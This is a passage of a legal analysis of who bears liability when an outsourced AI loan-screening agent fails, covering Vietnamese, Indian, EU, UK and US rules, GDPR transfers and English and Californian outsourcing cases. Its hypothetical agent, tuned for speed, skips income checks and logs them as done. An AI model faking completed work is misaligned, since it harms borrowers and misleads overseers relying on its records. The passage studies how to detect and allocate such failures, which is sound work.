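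Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules cover only systems that decide without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The California rules would still cover a lender whose loan officer approves every recommendation unread.

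### Vietnam

Vietnam goes further than Korea or Colorado in deciding who pays. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has been in force since 1 March 2026 and defines providers and deployers much as the EU does. It also defines a third role, the developer, as anyone who builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes part of a system and directly controls the technical methods, training data or model parameters. A vendor that avoids being a provider by keeping its name off the product would still be a developer, and after a serious incident it would have to repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities.

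Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires certification before use, they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins points out that the implementing decree doesn't make clear how the representative rule applies to cross-border services. This uncertainty affects a vendor that runs its agent in India and sends results to Hanoi.

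Article 29(2) makes the deployer compensate the victim if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone managed and used it according to the rules. The deployer can recover from the provider or developer only "if there is an agreement between the parties". A Vietnamese bank that uses a foreign company's credit-scoring system may well be a deployer, according to Conventus Law's *Companies Developing and Using AI in Vietnam*. If the bank signed the vendor's standard contract and that contract had no recourse clause, the bank would bear the whole loss. Its best way to avoid this would be to prove that the vendor broke the law, because ordinary civil liability would then apply to the vendor.

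The government's list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August 2026. Morrison Foerster counts 46 systems on it, only two of them in banking, so a lender has to check whether its loan agent is one of the two. Banking systems that were already running have until September 2027 to comply.

### India, where the vendor works

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The voluntary guidelines advise relying on existing laws for now instead of passing a separate AI law. They favour "graded" liability based on a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took. They also note that the Information Technology Act of 2000, whose categories were designed for internet intermediaries, may need updating to clarify how it applies to AI developers and deployers. None of this gives the German bank a claim against its vendor, but the guidelines could serve as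 evidence of what a careful Indian vendor does, particularly if the contract refers to them.

No Indian authority is responsible for checking that an AI system run for a lender in Frankfurt does what it should, and India's binding law mostly concerns other problems. The Information Technology Act makes it a crime to disclose personal information in breach of a contract. Directions issued in 2022 by CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, require companies to report cyber incidents within six hours, including attacks on AI systems, but nobody attacked the loan agent. India's data protection statute largely exempts vendors that process foreigners' data for foreign clients. The vendor's duties to the bank therefore come mainly from the contract it signed, which an Indian court can enforce under ordinary contract law.

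### The EU's rules for banks and their suppliers

Financial regulators have settled that a firm cannot outsource its responsibility. An international group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors set out the principle in 2005, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now applies it across the EU to nearly all technology services that financial firms buy. Under Article 28, a bank that uses such services remains fully responsible at all times for complying with DORA and with financial services law. This is true whether the bank is the provider or the deployer of its loan agent.

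DORA is stricter if the service supports a "critical or important function". That includes a function whose defective performance would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial services law. EU consumer credit law requires lenders to assess whether applicants can repay, so loan screening very probably qualifies. Article 30 then requires the contract to contain, among other terms:

- the countries where the vendor provides the service and processes data, with advance notice of any change
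- the conditions on which the vendor may subcontract
- help from the vendor during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance
- rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisor
- termination rights, and a transition period in which the vendor keeps working

The contract must also set "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets". Such targets can help or harm when an AI agent does the work. A bank that set targets only for turnaround times would risk the same failure as the loan desk. It also needs a target for the quality of the checks, such as the share of recorded income checks for which the vendor can produce evidence.

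DORA does not require an indemnity or set a minimum liability cap, so a contract can comply fully with Article 30 and still leave the bank with nearly all of the loss.

Further rules on subcontracting have applied since July 2025. For critical or important functions, the vendor must take responsibility for its subcontractors' services, monitor them and obtain audit rights for the bank. It must announce material changes early enough for the bank to object, and the bank can terminate the contract if the vendor goes ahead anyway. The EU's supervisory authorities also drafted an article on how banks should monitor the subcontracting chain, but the European Commission rejected it as beyond their mandate.

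Banks also keep a register of their technology suppliers, which has to include subcontractors that underpin a critical service, in particular those whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. The US model developer belongs in the register because the agent stops working when the model does. The Kenyan firm may not belong there, because the desk would go on processing applications if the firm's staff stopped work for a month, even though their grades helped to shape how the agent behaves. A test based on disruption can therefore miss the supplier that matters most for an alignment failure.

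The same question comes up with incident reporting. DORA's definition of an incident requires a breach of the "security" of a system. DORA takes the meaning of "security" from EU cybersecurity law, where it covers any event that may compromise the integrity of data, not just attacks and breakdowns. A bank that finds thousands of false income entries should therefore probably treat them as an incident.

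### Direct oversight of the largest suppliers

DORA also lets the EU supervise some suppliers directly. The European supervisory authorities designate as "critical" certain providers that many financial firms depend on. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Tata Consultancy Services. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it. Financial firms may use a designated provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of designation, which is a much heavier demand than Korea's requirement to appoint a representative.

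The lead overseer can request information, inspect the provider and recommend changes. If the provider refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. These penalties do not apply to a provider that cooperates but rejects the recommendations. The strongest pressure on a provider still comes through its clients, because national supervisors can respond to such a rejection, as a last resort, by ordering banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

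A mid-sized Indian vendor with a few European clients is unlikely to be designated. For the loan desk, the bank has to do the supervising.

### The United Kingdom and the Reserve Bank of India

The UK applies the same principle and adds personal accountability. In a statement on outsourcing that took effect in March 2022, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects boards and senior managers to remain responsible for outsourced work. It expects banks to accept subcontracting of important work only if the subcontractor grants equivalent access and audit rights. Under the UK's senior managers regime, the regulator can fine an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, as it did with TSB's former chief information officer after a failed IT migration. An executive who could be personally fined has a strong reason to ask what the vendor's agent is doing. Since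 January 2025, UK regulators have also had rules for "critical third parties", which the Treasury designates, but these rules do not relieve banks of their duties.

The Reserve Bank of India issued directions on IT outsourcing in 2023 and reissued its outsourcing rules in November 2025 when it consolidated its rulebook. Under these rules, a lender's board and senior management remain ultimately responsible for the outsourced activity. The lender must ensure that the vendor takes the same care as the lender would have taken. The vendor needs the lender's consent to subcontract, and the contract must make the vendor liable for its subcontractors' performance.

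These directions bind lenders that the Reserve Bank regulates, including foreign banks' branches in India, but not a German bank that buys a service from Bengaluru. If the same engineers run one loan agent for a bank in Mumbai and another for a bank in Frankfurt, the Reserve Bank is entitled to inspect their work on the first but has no role in the second.

### Who has a reason to watch the vendor

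AI laws that assign duties by a company's function give some of those duties to the company best placed to act. The vendor can see before launch that its score rewards only speed, and the bank usually can't. But companies may argue about their roles, as the Korean lender might, and a client may assume that checking is somebody else's job. This approach also depends on authorities being able to enforce the law against a company abroad. Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 would hardly deter a vendor that earns €8 million a year from one client. The AI Act's fines are a much stronger deterrent if an authority can collect them.

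If responsibility stays with the client, the supervisor can always act against a company that needs its licence. The bank then has good reason to test the vendor's work, and it can do so without understanding the model. If the agent fakes the income check in 5% of files, a bank that picks 60 files at random and asks for the evidence behind each check has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). At twenty minutes a file, this takes one employee about half a week. Reading the agent's own records would not reveal the fakes, because they show the faked checks as completed.

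However, sampling only finds the problem after the agent has started work, when some of the loans will already have gone out. The bank's responsibility also affects the vendor only through the contract. If the contract has a low liability cap and the bank would struggle to change suppliers, the vendor has less reason to prevent failures. The design also depends on a supervisor with power over the client, and a retailer that outsources its hiring has no such supervisor.

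From December 2027, the German loan desk will be subject to both the AI Act and DORA. If the vendor is the provider under the AI Act, it will answer for the agent's design and testing, while the bank will answer for oversight under that Act and for the whole outsourced function under DORA. By default, Article 74 of the AI Act gives enforcement over banks' high-risk systems to the financial supervisor, so BaFin, the German regulator, would probably enforce both laws. Until December 2027 only the bank has to answer, so it should use its audit rights now.

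In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would shift more responsibility to developers. People harmed by an AI product could sue its developer for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer that substantially modified the product would be liable as a developer, and a vendor that tunes a model for speed might well qualify. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal documents. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

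## Sending personal data to an offshore AI vendor

To screen a loan application, the vendor's agent needs the applicant's payslips, bank statements and address. An outsourcing contract alone does not allow the bank to send these to India. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank must first establish each company's role, approve the subcontractors and find a lawful way to transfer the data. These steps help determine who pays if the agent harms a customer. The GDPR requirements already apply, unlike the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

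### Controller and processor

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The bank is the controller at the loan desk because it decided to assess applicants and chose what to assess. The vendor is its processor, and it can choose the software and servers without losing that status. Authorities look at what the companies actually do, so calling the vendor a processor in the contract doesn't make it one. These roles are separate from those in the AI Act, so a vendor can be the provider of the agent and still be only a processor of the data the agent reads.

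Article 28 prescribes much of the contract between the bank and the vendor. Earlier EU law also required a contract, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2020) it often contained only very basic obligations. Now the vendor must promise, among other things, to process data only on the bank's documented instructions. If those instructions require the vendor to compare each applicant's stated income with a payslip, an AI agent that skips the comparison has departed from them, and the vendor can be directly liable to the customers. If the instructions only tell the vendor to screen applications, the vendor can argue that it did so even if its agent skipped the comparison.

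Detailed instructions also help the bank avoid fines. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way incompatible with the controller's arrangements. If the bank never wrote down the income check, it would struggle to show that skipping the check was incompatible with its arrangements.

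### When the vendor trains on the bank's data

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. The vendor remains a processor if it tunes the bank's agent on the bank's loan files at the bank's request. If it copies those files to train a product for other lenders, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller. It then needs its own legal ground for using the files, must inform the applicants and loses the narrower liability of a processor. The bank remains the controller for the original screening and may also be at fault for choosing or supervising the vendor badly.

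"Service improvement" clauses are harder to classify. A vendor that uses the bank's files to improve a shared model for all its clients, including the bank, has probably gone beyond the bank's purpose, whatever the contract calls the work. The bank's permission isn't enough to fix this, because the bank would then be disclosing data to another controller and would need a legal ground to do so.

The skipped income checks probably make the vendor a processor that broke its instructions, rather than a controller. The vendor scored the agent on speed, but it used the data only to screen loans for the bank.

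### Approving the sub-processors

The Kenyan firm's staff read loan files when they grade the agent's outputs, so the firm is a sub-processor (a processor that another processor hires). The US developer is also a sub-processor if the files pass through its servers, even if no employee looks at them. If the vendor runs the model in its own cloud account and no data reach the developer, the developer has no GDPR role in the loan desk's work.

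The vendor needs the bank's written permission to use sub-processors. If the permission is general, the vendor has to tell the bank about changes so that the bank can object. It is debatable whether an objection amounts to a veto. The Society for Computers and Law's *Data Protection* argues that a right to terminate should be enough, because a single customer shouldn't be able to dictate how a large cloud provider runs its business. That argument is reasonable for cloud storage but less convincing for a vendor that built the loan agent to order, since the bank can't easily replace it.

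The bank also has to know who is in the chain. In October 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out what this involves in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*. Under the opinion, as the law firm HSF Kramer summarises it, a controller must always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor, with a description of who does what. IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains* adds that the controller must check whether each of them can meet the GDPR's requirements. The check can be lighter when the risk is low, but it is still required. The Kenyan firm may be missing from the bank's DORA register, but the bank must still have these details for it.

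Article 28(4) requires the vendor to impose the same data protection obligations on its sub-processors. If a sub-processor fails to meet them, the vendor remains fully liable to the bank. The vendor is therefore liable if a Kenyan grader leaks payslips, even if the vendor did nothing wrong. The rule covers only data protection, so if a sub-processor handles the files lawfully but grades them badly, the bank has to rely on its commercial contract.

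### Compensation under Article 82

Anyone who suffers damage because of a GDPR infringement has a right to compensation under Article 82, including for distress and other non-financial harm. The claimant must prove the infringement, the damage and the causal link. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate, and a file that records an income check nobody made contains a false statement about the applicant. A customer who fell into debt would still have to persuade the court that the false entry led to the loan. The bank could reply that the loss comes from a breach of lending law, which has its own remedies.

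Under the GDPR, a controller involved in unlawful processing is liable for the damage the processing causes, while a processor is liable only if it breached a duty the regulation places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that a controller can't avoid liability merely by pointing out that someone under its authority failed to follow instructions.

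If several companies are responsible, each owes the customer the whole amount, and whichever one pays can recover the others' shares. Suppose 500 customers lose €2,000 each, or €1 million in total, and sue the bank because it is the only company they know. The bank pays. A court then finds the bank 20% responsible because it never sampled the files, and the vendor 70% responsible because its scoring led the agent to skip checks. The Kenyan firm is 10% responsible because its graders ignored an instruction to flag files without payslips. Who bears the loss depends on who has money:

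| Companies able to pay | Bank bears | Vendor bears | Kenyan firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | €200,000 | €700,000 | €100,000 |
| Bank and vendor | €200,000 | €800,000 | €0 |
| Bank only | €1,000,000 | €0 | €0 |

The customers receive €1 million in every case. If the Kenyan firm can't pay, the vendor bears the Kenyan firm's share under Article 28(4). If the vendor can't pay either, the bank bears the full amount.

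### The transfer and the standard clauses

Sending personal data to Bengaluru counts as a transfer under the GDPR, and so does giving an engineer there remote access to it on a server in Frankfurt. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in China had remote access to European users' data, and TikTok appealed.

The European Commission can declare that a country protects personal data adequately, and companies can then send data there without further safeguards. It has made no such decision for India. Clifford Chance's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2023) predicted that India's exemption for outsourcing companies would probably prevent such a decision. The bank therefore needs another safeguard, usually the Commission's standard contractual clauses. These model terms from 2021 have versions for different sender and recipient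 roles, and the parties may add to them but not contradict them.

Before they sign, the bank and the vendor have to assess whether Indian law would stop the vendor from keeping its promises, for example by letting the authorities demand the files. The EDPB expects a vendor to make the same assessment before it signs with a sub-processor. A bank that skips the assessment is itself at fault, which could increase its share when a court divides responsibility.

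Clause 12 of the standard clauses makes the vendor liable to customers for damage that it or its sub-processors cause by breaching the customers' rights under the clauses. The bank is liable for the same damage and can reclaim the vendor's share. The GDPR may not directly bind a vendor without an EU office, in which case customers might have no claim against it under Article 82. The clauses give them a contractual claim, which they can bring in the EU country where they live.

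A liability cap in the commercial contract can't reduce what either company owes the customers. The customers never agreed to the cap, and the clauses override any conflicting term in the companies' other agreements. If customers lose €12 million because of the vendor's breach, they can claim all of it from the vendor despite a cap of €8 million.

It is less clear whether the cap limits what the vendor owes the bank. Suppose the bank has paid the €12 million and the vendor is 75% responsible. The vendor's share is €9 million, but the cap would leave the bank bearing €1 million of that. However, the Commission wrote in its 2022 guidance that liability caps may not contradict or undermine the clauses' liability rules. The bank therefore has a good argument for recovering the full €9 million, to the extent that the loss comes from a breach of the clauses.

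Large vendors often sign through a European subsidiary, which then exports the data to its parent under another version of the clauses. The bank and its customers can sue that subsidiary in an EU court, though the subsidiary may have few assets.

### Transfers to the US developer

American companies can join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission recognised as adequate in July 2023. They promise to follow its data protection rules, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces those promises. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in November 2026.

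The Court of Justice struck down both of the framework's predecessors, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the current framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

A second challenge may follow from a 2026 US Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld the president's dismissal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The EU's approval of the framework refers explicitly to the FTC's independence. The privacy group noyb, whose honorary chair Max Schrems brought the cases against the framework's two predecessors, sees major implications for transfers (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*). In July the EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework. Officials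 from both sides told a conference in November that they remain confident in it, and Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said that the ruling does not affect other transfer tools such as the standard clauses.

Klingvall is probably right about *Slaughter*, because other authorities enforce those tools. A victory for Latombe could do more damage, because he objects to bulk data collection by US intelligence agencies and to the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about it, and a bank that relies on the standard clauses has to assess the same surveillance law. The bank should still have the clauses signed as a fallback and ask whether the vendor could run the model on European servers.

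### India's data protection act

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 and is bringing it into force in stages. The definitions and the provisions that set up a Data Protection Board took effect on 13 November 2025. A year later, companies could start applying to register as consent managers, which help people give and withdraw consent. Verma asks in *DPDP Dilemma* (2026) whether the Board is ready for them. The provisions that matter most to an outsourcing vendor, including the main duties, the penalties and the outsourcing exemption, start in May 2027. Dhumal notes in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet* that companies are already redrafting contracts as if the transfer rules applied.

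Section 17(1)(d) of *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) exempts data about people outside India from most of the Act's duties when someone based in India processes it under a contract with a person outside India. Individuals' rights under the Act and the power to restrict transfers abroad do not apply to such data either. The exemption depends on the applicant's location, not their nationality, so it does not cover the data of a German living in Pune who applies to the bank in Frankfurt. It is unclear whether the exemption protects an Indian subcontractor whose own contract is with the Indian vendor.

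The exemption leaves two duties in place, responsibility for complying with the Act and reasonable security. Both bind the "data fiduciary" (the Act's term for a controller), which at the loan desk is the German bank, and both cover work that a processor does on its behalf. Read literally, the Act exempts the Indian vendor from almost all its requirements and leaves the bank answerable in India for the vendor's security, with a maximum penalty of 2.5 billion rupees (over €20 million). It is unclear whether the Board would pursue a foreign bank.

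The vendor would probably lose the exemption if it trained its own product on the bank's files. It would then be a data fiduciary and would no longer be processing the data under the bank's contract. Indian law would require the applicants' consent or another ground that the Act recognises.

The Act doesn't compensate victims, because its penalties go to the Indian state. Until May 2027, section 43A of the older Information Technology Act makes companies liable for negligent security when they handle sensitive personal data (AZB & Partners, 2025). The new Act repeals that section on the day its own main duties start. Section 43A never fit the loan agent's failure well, since skipping an income check isn't a security lapse. But after the repeal, a German customer whose payslip leaks in Bengaluru will depend even more on the GDPR and the standard clauses.

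### A US rule that can block a vendor contract

Some laws forbid a transfer or attach conditions to it, regardless of how the companies divide liability. One US rule, which has applied since 8 April 2025, is meant to keep Americans' sensitive data away from foreign adversaries. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page describes its restrictions as "effectively export controls". The rule names six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers certain people and companies with ties to those countries, such as a company based elsewhere that is at least half Chinese-owned.

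The final rule, *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), bars some deals outright. A US hospital, for example, may not give a Chinese vendor access to bulk genomic data. Most other vendor agreements involving bulk sensitive data are "restricted", which means the US company may sign them only if it meets federal security requirements, and must also carry out due diligence and audits. For financial data, "bulk" means records on more than 10,000 US persons within twelve months, and the rule applies even if the company encrypts the data or removes names.

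If a lender in Ohio hired the Indian vendor, the rule would not normally restrict the contract, because India is not one of the six listed countries. The rule would apply if a Chinese group owned half of the vendor, and it could apply if the vendor sent 20,000 of the lender's loan files to a firm in Shenzhen for grading. An article in the National Law Review therefore urges US companies to "know their vendors" outside the six countries too. The US company is responsible for compliance, and a wilful violation can be a crime. An indemnity from the vendor might cover some of the costs, but it can't make the transfer lawful.

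### How data rules can remove the evidence

Suppose a borrower defaults eighteen months after the agent approved the loan and asks how the bank checked their income. The answer may have been in the agent's records, but the GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it once it has served its purpose. The US developer may have deleted the model's inputs and outputs after a month. If the bank has changed vendors since, Article 28 required the old vendor to return the files or delete them, which is easier.

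Missing records hurt whichever company has to prove its case. Under Article 82, a company has to prove that it was not responsible, so a vendor that deleted its logs has lost its best defence against customers. But when the bank seeks recourse from the vendor, the bank usually has to prove the vendor's share of the responsibility, which is harder without the logs.

India's rules partly work in the opposite direction. Under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), companies will have to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year and then erase them, unless another law requires longer retention. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* notes that the draft had required this only for records needed to detect unauthorised access. The wider duty probably doesn't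 cover the German loan files, because the outsourcing exemption excludes them from that part of the Act. The narrower duty probably does, because it implements the Act's security duty, which still applies under the exemption. Access logs can show that the agent opened a customer's file, though perhaps not whether it read the payslip. They may also be erased after a year, six months before this borrower complains.

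Localisation rules create a different problem, because the records exist but cannot legally leave the country. The Indian government will be able to require companies it designates as "significant" to keep specified personal data in India, along with traffic data about its flow. Hrangbung notes in *From Localisation Debates to a Negative List* that India's banking, securities and insurance regulators add their own requirements. The Reserve Bank of India, for instance, has required companies to store payment data only in India since 2018. A company that processes a payment abroad must delete the data there within a day. A US developer investigating why its model misrouted Indian payments could find that its own copy had been deleted and that the remaining one was in India.

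### Keeping records that investigators can use

The bank can resolve much of this conflict by deciding in advance which records it needs. An investigator doesn't need the payslip to find out whether the agent checked someone's income. A log could list the file number, the time, the model version and which documents the agent opened. The investigator could then see if the agent had marked the check as done without opening a payslip, and the log wouldn't contain anyone's salary. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, has to write these entries.

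Investigators can't tell from such a log why the agent skipped the check. They may need the full text of what the model received and produced, which the bank could keep for a random sample of applications. If the desk handles 100,000 applications a year and the bank keeps the full text for 2% of them, it has 2,000 complete records. If the agent fakes 5% of its checks, about 100 of those records will contain a faked check.

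The bank should keep the log in Germany, in a store that the vendor's systems can add entries to but the vendor can't edit. The records then survive the end of the contract and the vendor's insolvency. Engineers in Bengaluru would still need the standard clauses to read the records remotely. For a client in Mumbai, the vendor would set up a second store in India.

The GDPR allows companies to keep data they need for legal claims, so the bank can base its retention period on how long customers have to sue, if it records its reasons. From December 2027, the AI Act's logging duties will also set a minimum retention period for some records. The contract should let either company halt deletion throughout the chain once it learns of a possible failure, and should require the vendor to return records before deleting them. If the vendor disappears or becomes insolvent, the standard clauses give the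 bank the right to directly instruct sub-processors to return the data.

If records can't leave a country, the companies can agree on a local expert who examines the logs there and reports the findings without personal data. The model developer's engineers can send tests for the expert to run. The companies should agree on this before anything goes wrong, because a vendor under suspicion has little reason to give anyone access. If the bank holds the only log, the vendor can't defend itself once its login expires, so it should ask for a right to read the relevant entries for as long as the bank can sue it.

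## What courts and regulators decided in IT outsourcing disputes

The bank can use good records to find out what its agent did, but how much it recovers from the vendor depends largely on how a court interprets their contract. The closest precedents concern ordinary outsourced IT, such as an insurance system that was never delivered and a bank migration that locked customers out. One recent dispute involved AI, but only as a tool for drafting a report. All of them come from England, California or Australia. A German or Indian court need not follow them, although parties to international outsourcing contracts often choose English law.

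### Clorox and the help desk

Cognizant, an American IT firm with most of its staff in India, ran the service desk for the household products company Clorox. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a hacker phoned the desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for new passwords. Staff allegedly provided them without checking the caller's identity, although Clorox had given them a written procedure for doing so. The hacker got into Clorox's network and disrupted production. Clorox sued in a California state court in 2025 for $380 million, about $50 million of it for cleanup and most of the rest for lost sales.

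Cognizant responded publicly that Clorox had hired it for narrow help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's defences inept. A court could find that checking callers was Cognizant's job and still reduce the damages for negligence because better internal security would have contained the intruder.

Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported in March that the judge had dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation and let most of the suit proceed. A ruling at this stage does not decide whether any claim is true, but Clorox lost a claim that could have helped it overcome a cap on damages. California law does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that the same statute also defeats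 caps on damages for wilful harm. Clorox also alleges gross negligence, which is less certain to defeat a cap.

The loan vendor could make nearly the same defence as Cognizant, that the bank hired it to process applications and not to manage credit risk. The bank's best answer would be a contract term requiring an income check on every file. Without that term, the bank would have to argue that any competent screening service includes the check, which is probably true but would take expert witnesses to establish. Some service desks now use AI agents to reset passwords, so the next case of this kind may well involve an agent that its vendor scored on how fast it closed tickets.

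### Soteria, IBM and the money already spent

Even a client that proves a breach may find that the contract excludes the kind of loss it suffered. In June 2015 the insurer CIS General Insurance, later renamed Soteria, hired IBM to supply a new IT system and manage it for ten years. HK Legal's *Court of Appeal finds that Limitation of Liability Clause does not Exclude* puts the price at £175.8 million. IBM had difficulties with its subcontractor and missed milestones, according to Bird & Bird's *English Court of Appeal overturns controversial decision on wasted expenditure*. The insurer then refused to pay an invoice for £2.9 million, and IBM terminated the contract. The High Court found IBM had no right to terminate, because it could do so only over undisputed invoices and it knew the insurer disputed this one. IBM never delivered the system, and the insurer claimed £132 million it had spent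 in expectation of it.

IBM relied on clause 23.3, which excluded liability for "loss of profit, revenue, savings (including anticipated savings)". Under English law, a party whose contract is broken can claim either the profit it would have made or the money it wasted, but not both. The High Court valued the insurer's wasted spending at £122 million but awarded none of it. It reasoned that a company spends money to earn a return, so a claim for wasted spending is a claim for lost profit calculated another way. The insurer was left with about £13 million for IBM's other breaches.

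The Court of Appeal reversed this in April 2022, for reasons that 39 Essex Chambers' *Exclusion of claims for wasted expenditure* (2022) sets out. The clause listed many kinds of loss but not wasted expenditure, and a party can give up a valuable right only in clear words. The court also thought lost profit and wasted expenditure differ in substance, because lost profit depends on guesses about what would have happened, while a client can prove wasted spending with invoices and receipts. The insurer's main loss was the system itself, so IBM's reading would have left it with no claim for the lost bargain. The outcome also makes commercial sense, because the insurer gave up the gains it hoped for and kept its claim to the money it had already spent.

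The insurer recovered only part of that money. The contract had one liability cap for building the system and another for running it. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the insurer tried to rely on both caps, which would have allowed a net claim of £96 million. The court applied only the cap for building, because the project never got beyond that stage. SCL's *Court of Appeal rules in Soteria v IBM* (2022) gives the final sum as £80,574,168. The insurer therefore bore at least £41 million of the proven waste, before interest and costs.

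Separate liability caps for building and running a system would be awkward to apply to a loan agent that the vendor retunes every month. If the agent learned to skip checks in the first round of tuning but caused most of the harm a year later, each company would argue for the cap that suited it. The bank would also find it harder than Soteria did to claim its spending was wasted, since the vendor delivered the agent and it processed some applications properly. The bank would more naturally claim the cost of re-checking loans and compensating customers.

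The amount recovered also depends on whether a court applies a liability cap before or after netting the parties' debts. In a later case, a German software company called Topalsson and Rolls-Royce Motor Cars each owed the other money under a contract that capped "the total liability of either party to the other" at €5 million. Mondaq's *Topalsson GmbH v Rolls-Royce Motor Cars Ltd* describes how the Court of Appeal applied the cap to each company's debt before setting one against the other. Suppose the loan vendor owes the bank €12 million, the bank owes the vendor €2 million in unpaid invoices, and a similar clause sets the cap at €8 million. The bank receives €6 million (8 − 2) if the court applies the cap first, but €8 million if it nets the debts first, because the cap then applies to the remaining €10 million.

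### BSkyB, EDS and a false promise

In July 2000 Electronic Data Systems (EDS), later part of Hewlett-Packard, won a tender to build a customer management system for the broadcaster Sky. Reports put the price at £48 million or £54 million, and the contract capped EDS's liability at £30 million. The project ran late, and Sky sued in August 2004 for £709 million, according to vLex's *Lessons from the recent BSkyB v EDS Judgment*.

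Sky won in January 2010, mainly because of one statement EDS made before the contract. *False alarm?* (Dodd and Albertini, 2010) reports that EDS had fraudulently misrepresented how quickly it could deliver. EDS had not properly analysed how long the work would take when it assured Sky that it could meet the timetable. CMS's *Sow the wind reap the whirlwind* explains that the £30 million liability cap did not apply because the contract preserved liability for fraud.

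Most of Sky's other accusations about the sales process failed. Mulley, in *BSkyB v EDS*, reports that the judge rejected claims about staffing, cost and how well proven the technology was. Sky proved a breach of contract and a negligent misstatement, but according to Law Journal Newsletters (2010) damages for both were capped. Sky could therefore recover at most £30 million for the late project as a breach of contract, but several times that for deceit. EDS's owner settled in June 2010 for £318 million including costs, more than ten times the cap. DWW's *Case comment BSkyB Ltd & Anor v HP Enterprise Services UK Ltd* (2010) compares the settlement with a contract price of £48 million.

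EDS also argued that Sky had caused the failure itself by changing its requirements and neglecting its own tasks. According to Mondaq's *The BSkyB and EDS litigation*, this argument became irrelevant to the deceit claim once Sky had proved the lie. The same rule would help a bank that never sampled its vendor's files but could prove that the vendor had lied.

Deceit is hard to prove. The trial between Sky and EDS lasted 110 days and involved 70 witnesses and half a million documents, and the outcome depended heavily on whom the judge believed. A senior EDS executive gave false evidence about earning an MBA, which Sky's barrister exposed by obtaining the same degree from the same website for a dog. Few clients will have such clear evidence against an opposing witness.

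English law treats a statement as fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. If the loan vendor's sales team told the bank that the agent "verifies every applicant's income" and knew that nobody had tested this, the bank could argue that the liability cap should not apply. A salesperson who honestly trusted a misleadingly good internal test would be negligent at worst, and the cap would still apply. Similarly, under German law nobody can exclude liability in advance for their own intentional wrongdoing. Under either law, the bank should keep the sales slides and ask for the test results behind them.

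### TSB, Sabis and the duty to supervise

A client may also pay for failing to supervise its supplier. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved off an IT platform it rented from Lloyds. Sabis, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish owner Sabadell, had built the new platform and would run it. The customer data arrived intact, but many people could not use online or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. Some faults lasted for months.

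Sabis depended on 85 other companies, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains the penalty on TSB, describes how the bank decided to test its new platform. The platform had two data centres designed to run at the same time, but weeks before the launch TSB accepted a proposal from Sabis to test only one. The bank's IT department did not see this as a risk, so it made the decision informally, kept no record and told no senior committee. After the launch, faults in the way the two centres worked together broke customers' online sessions.

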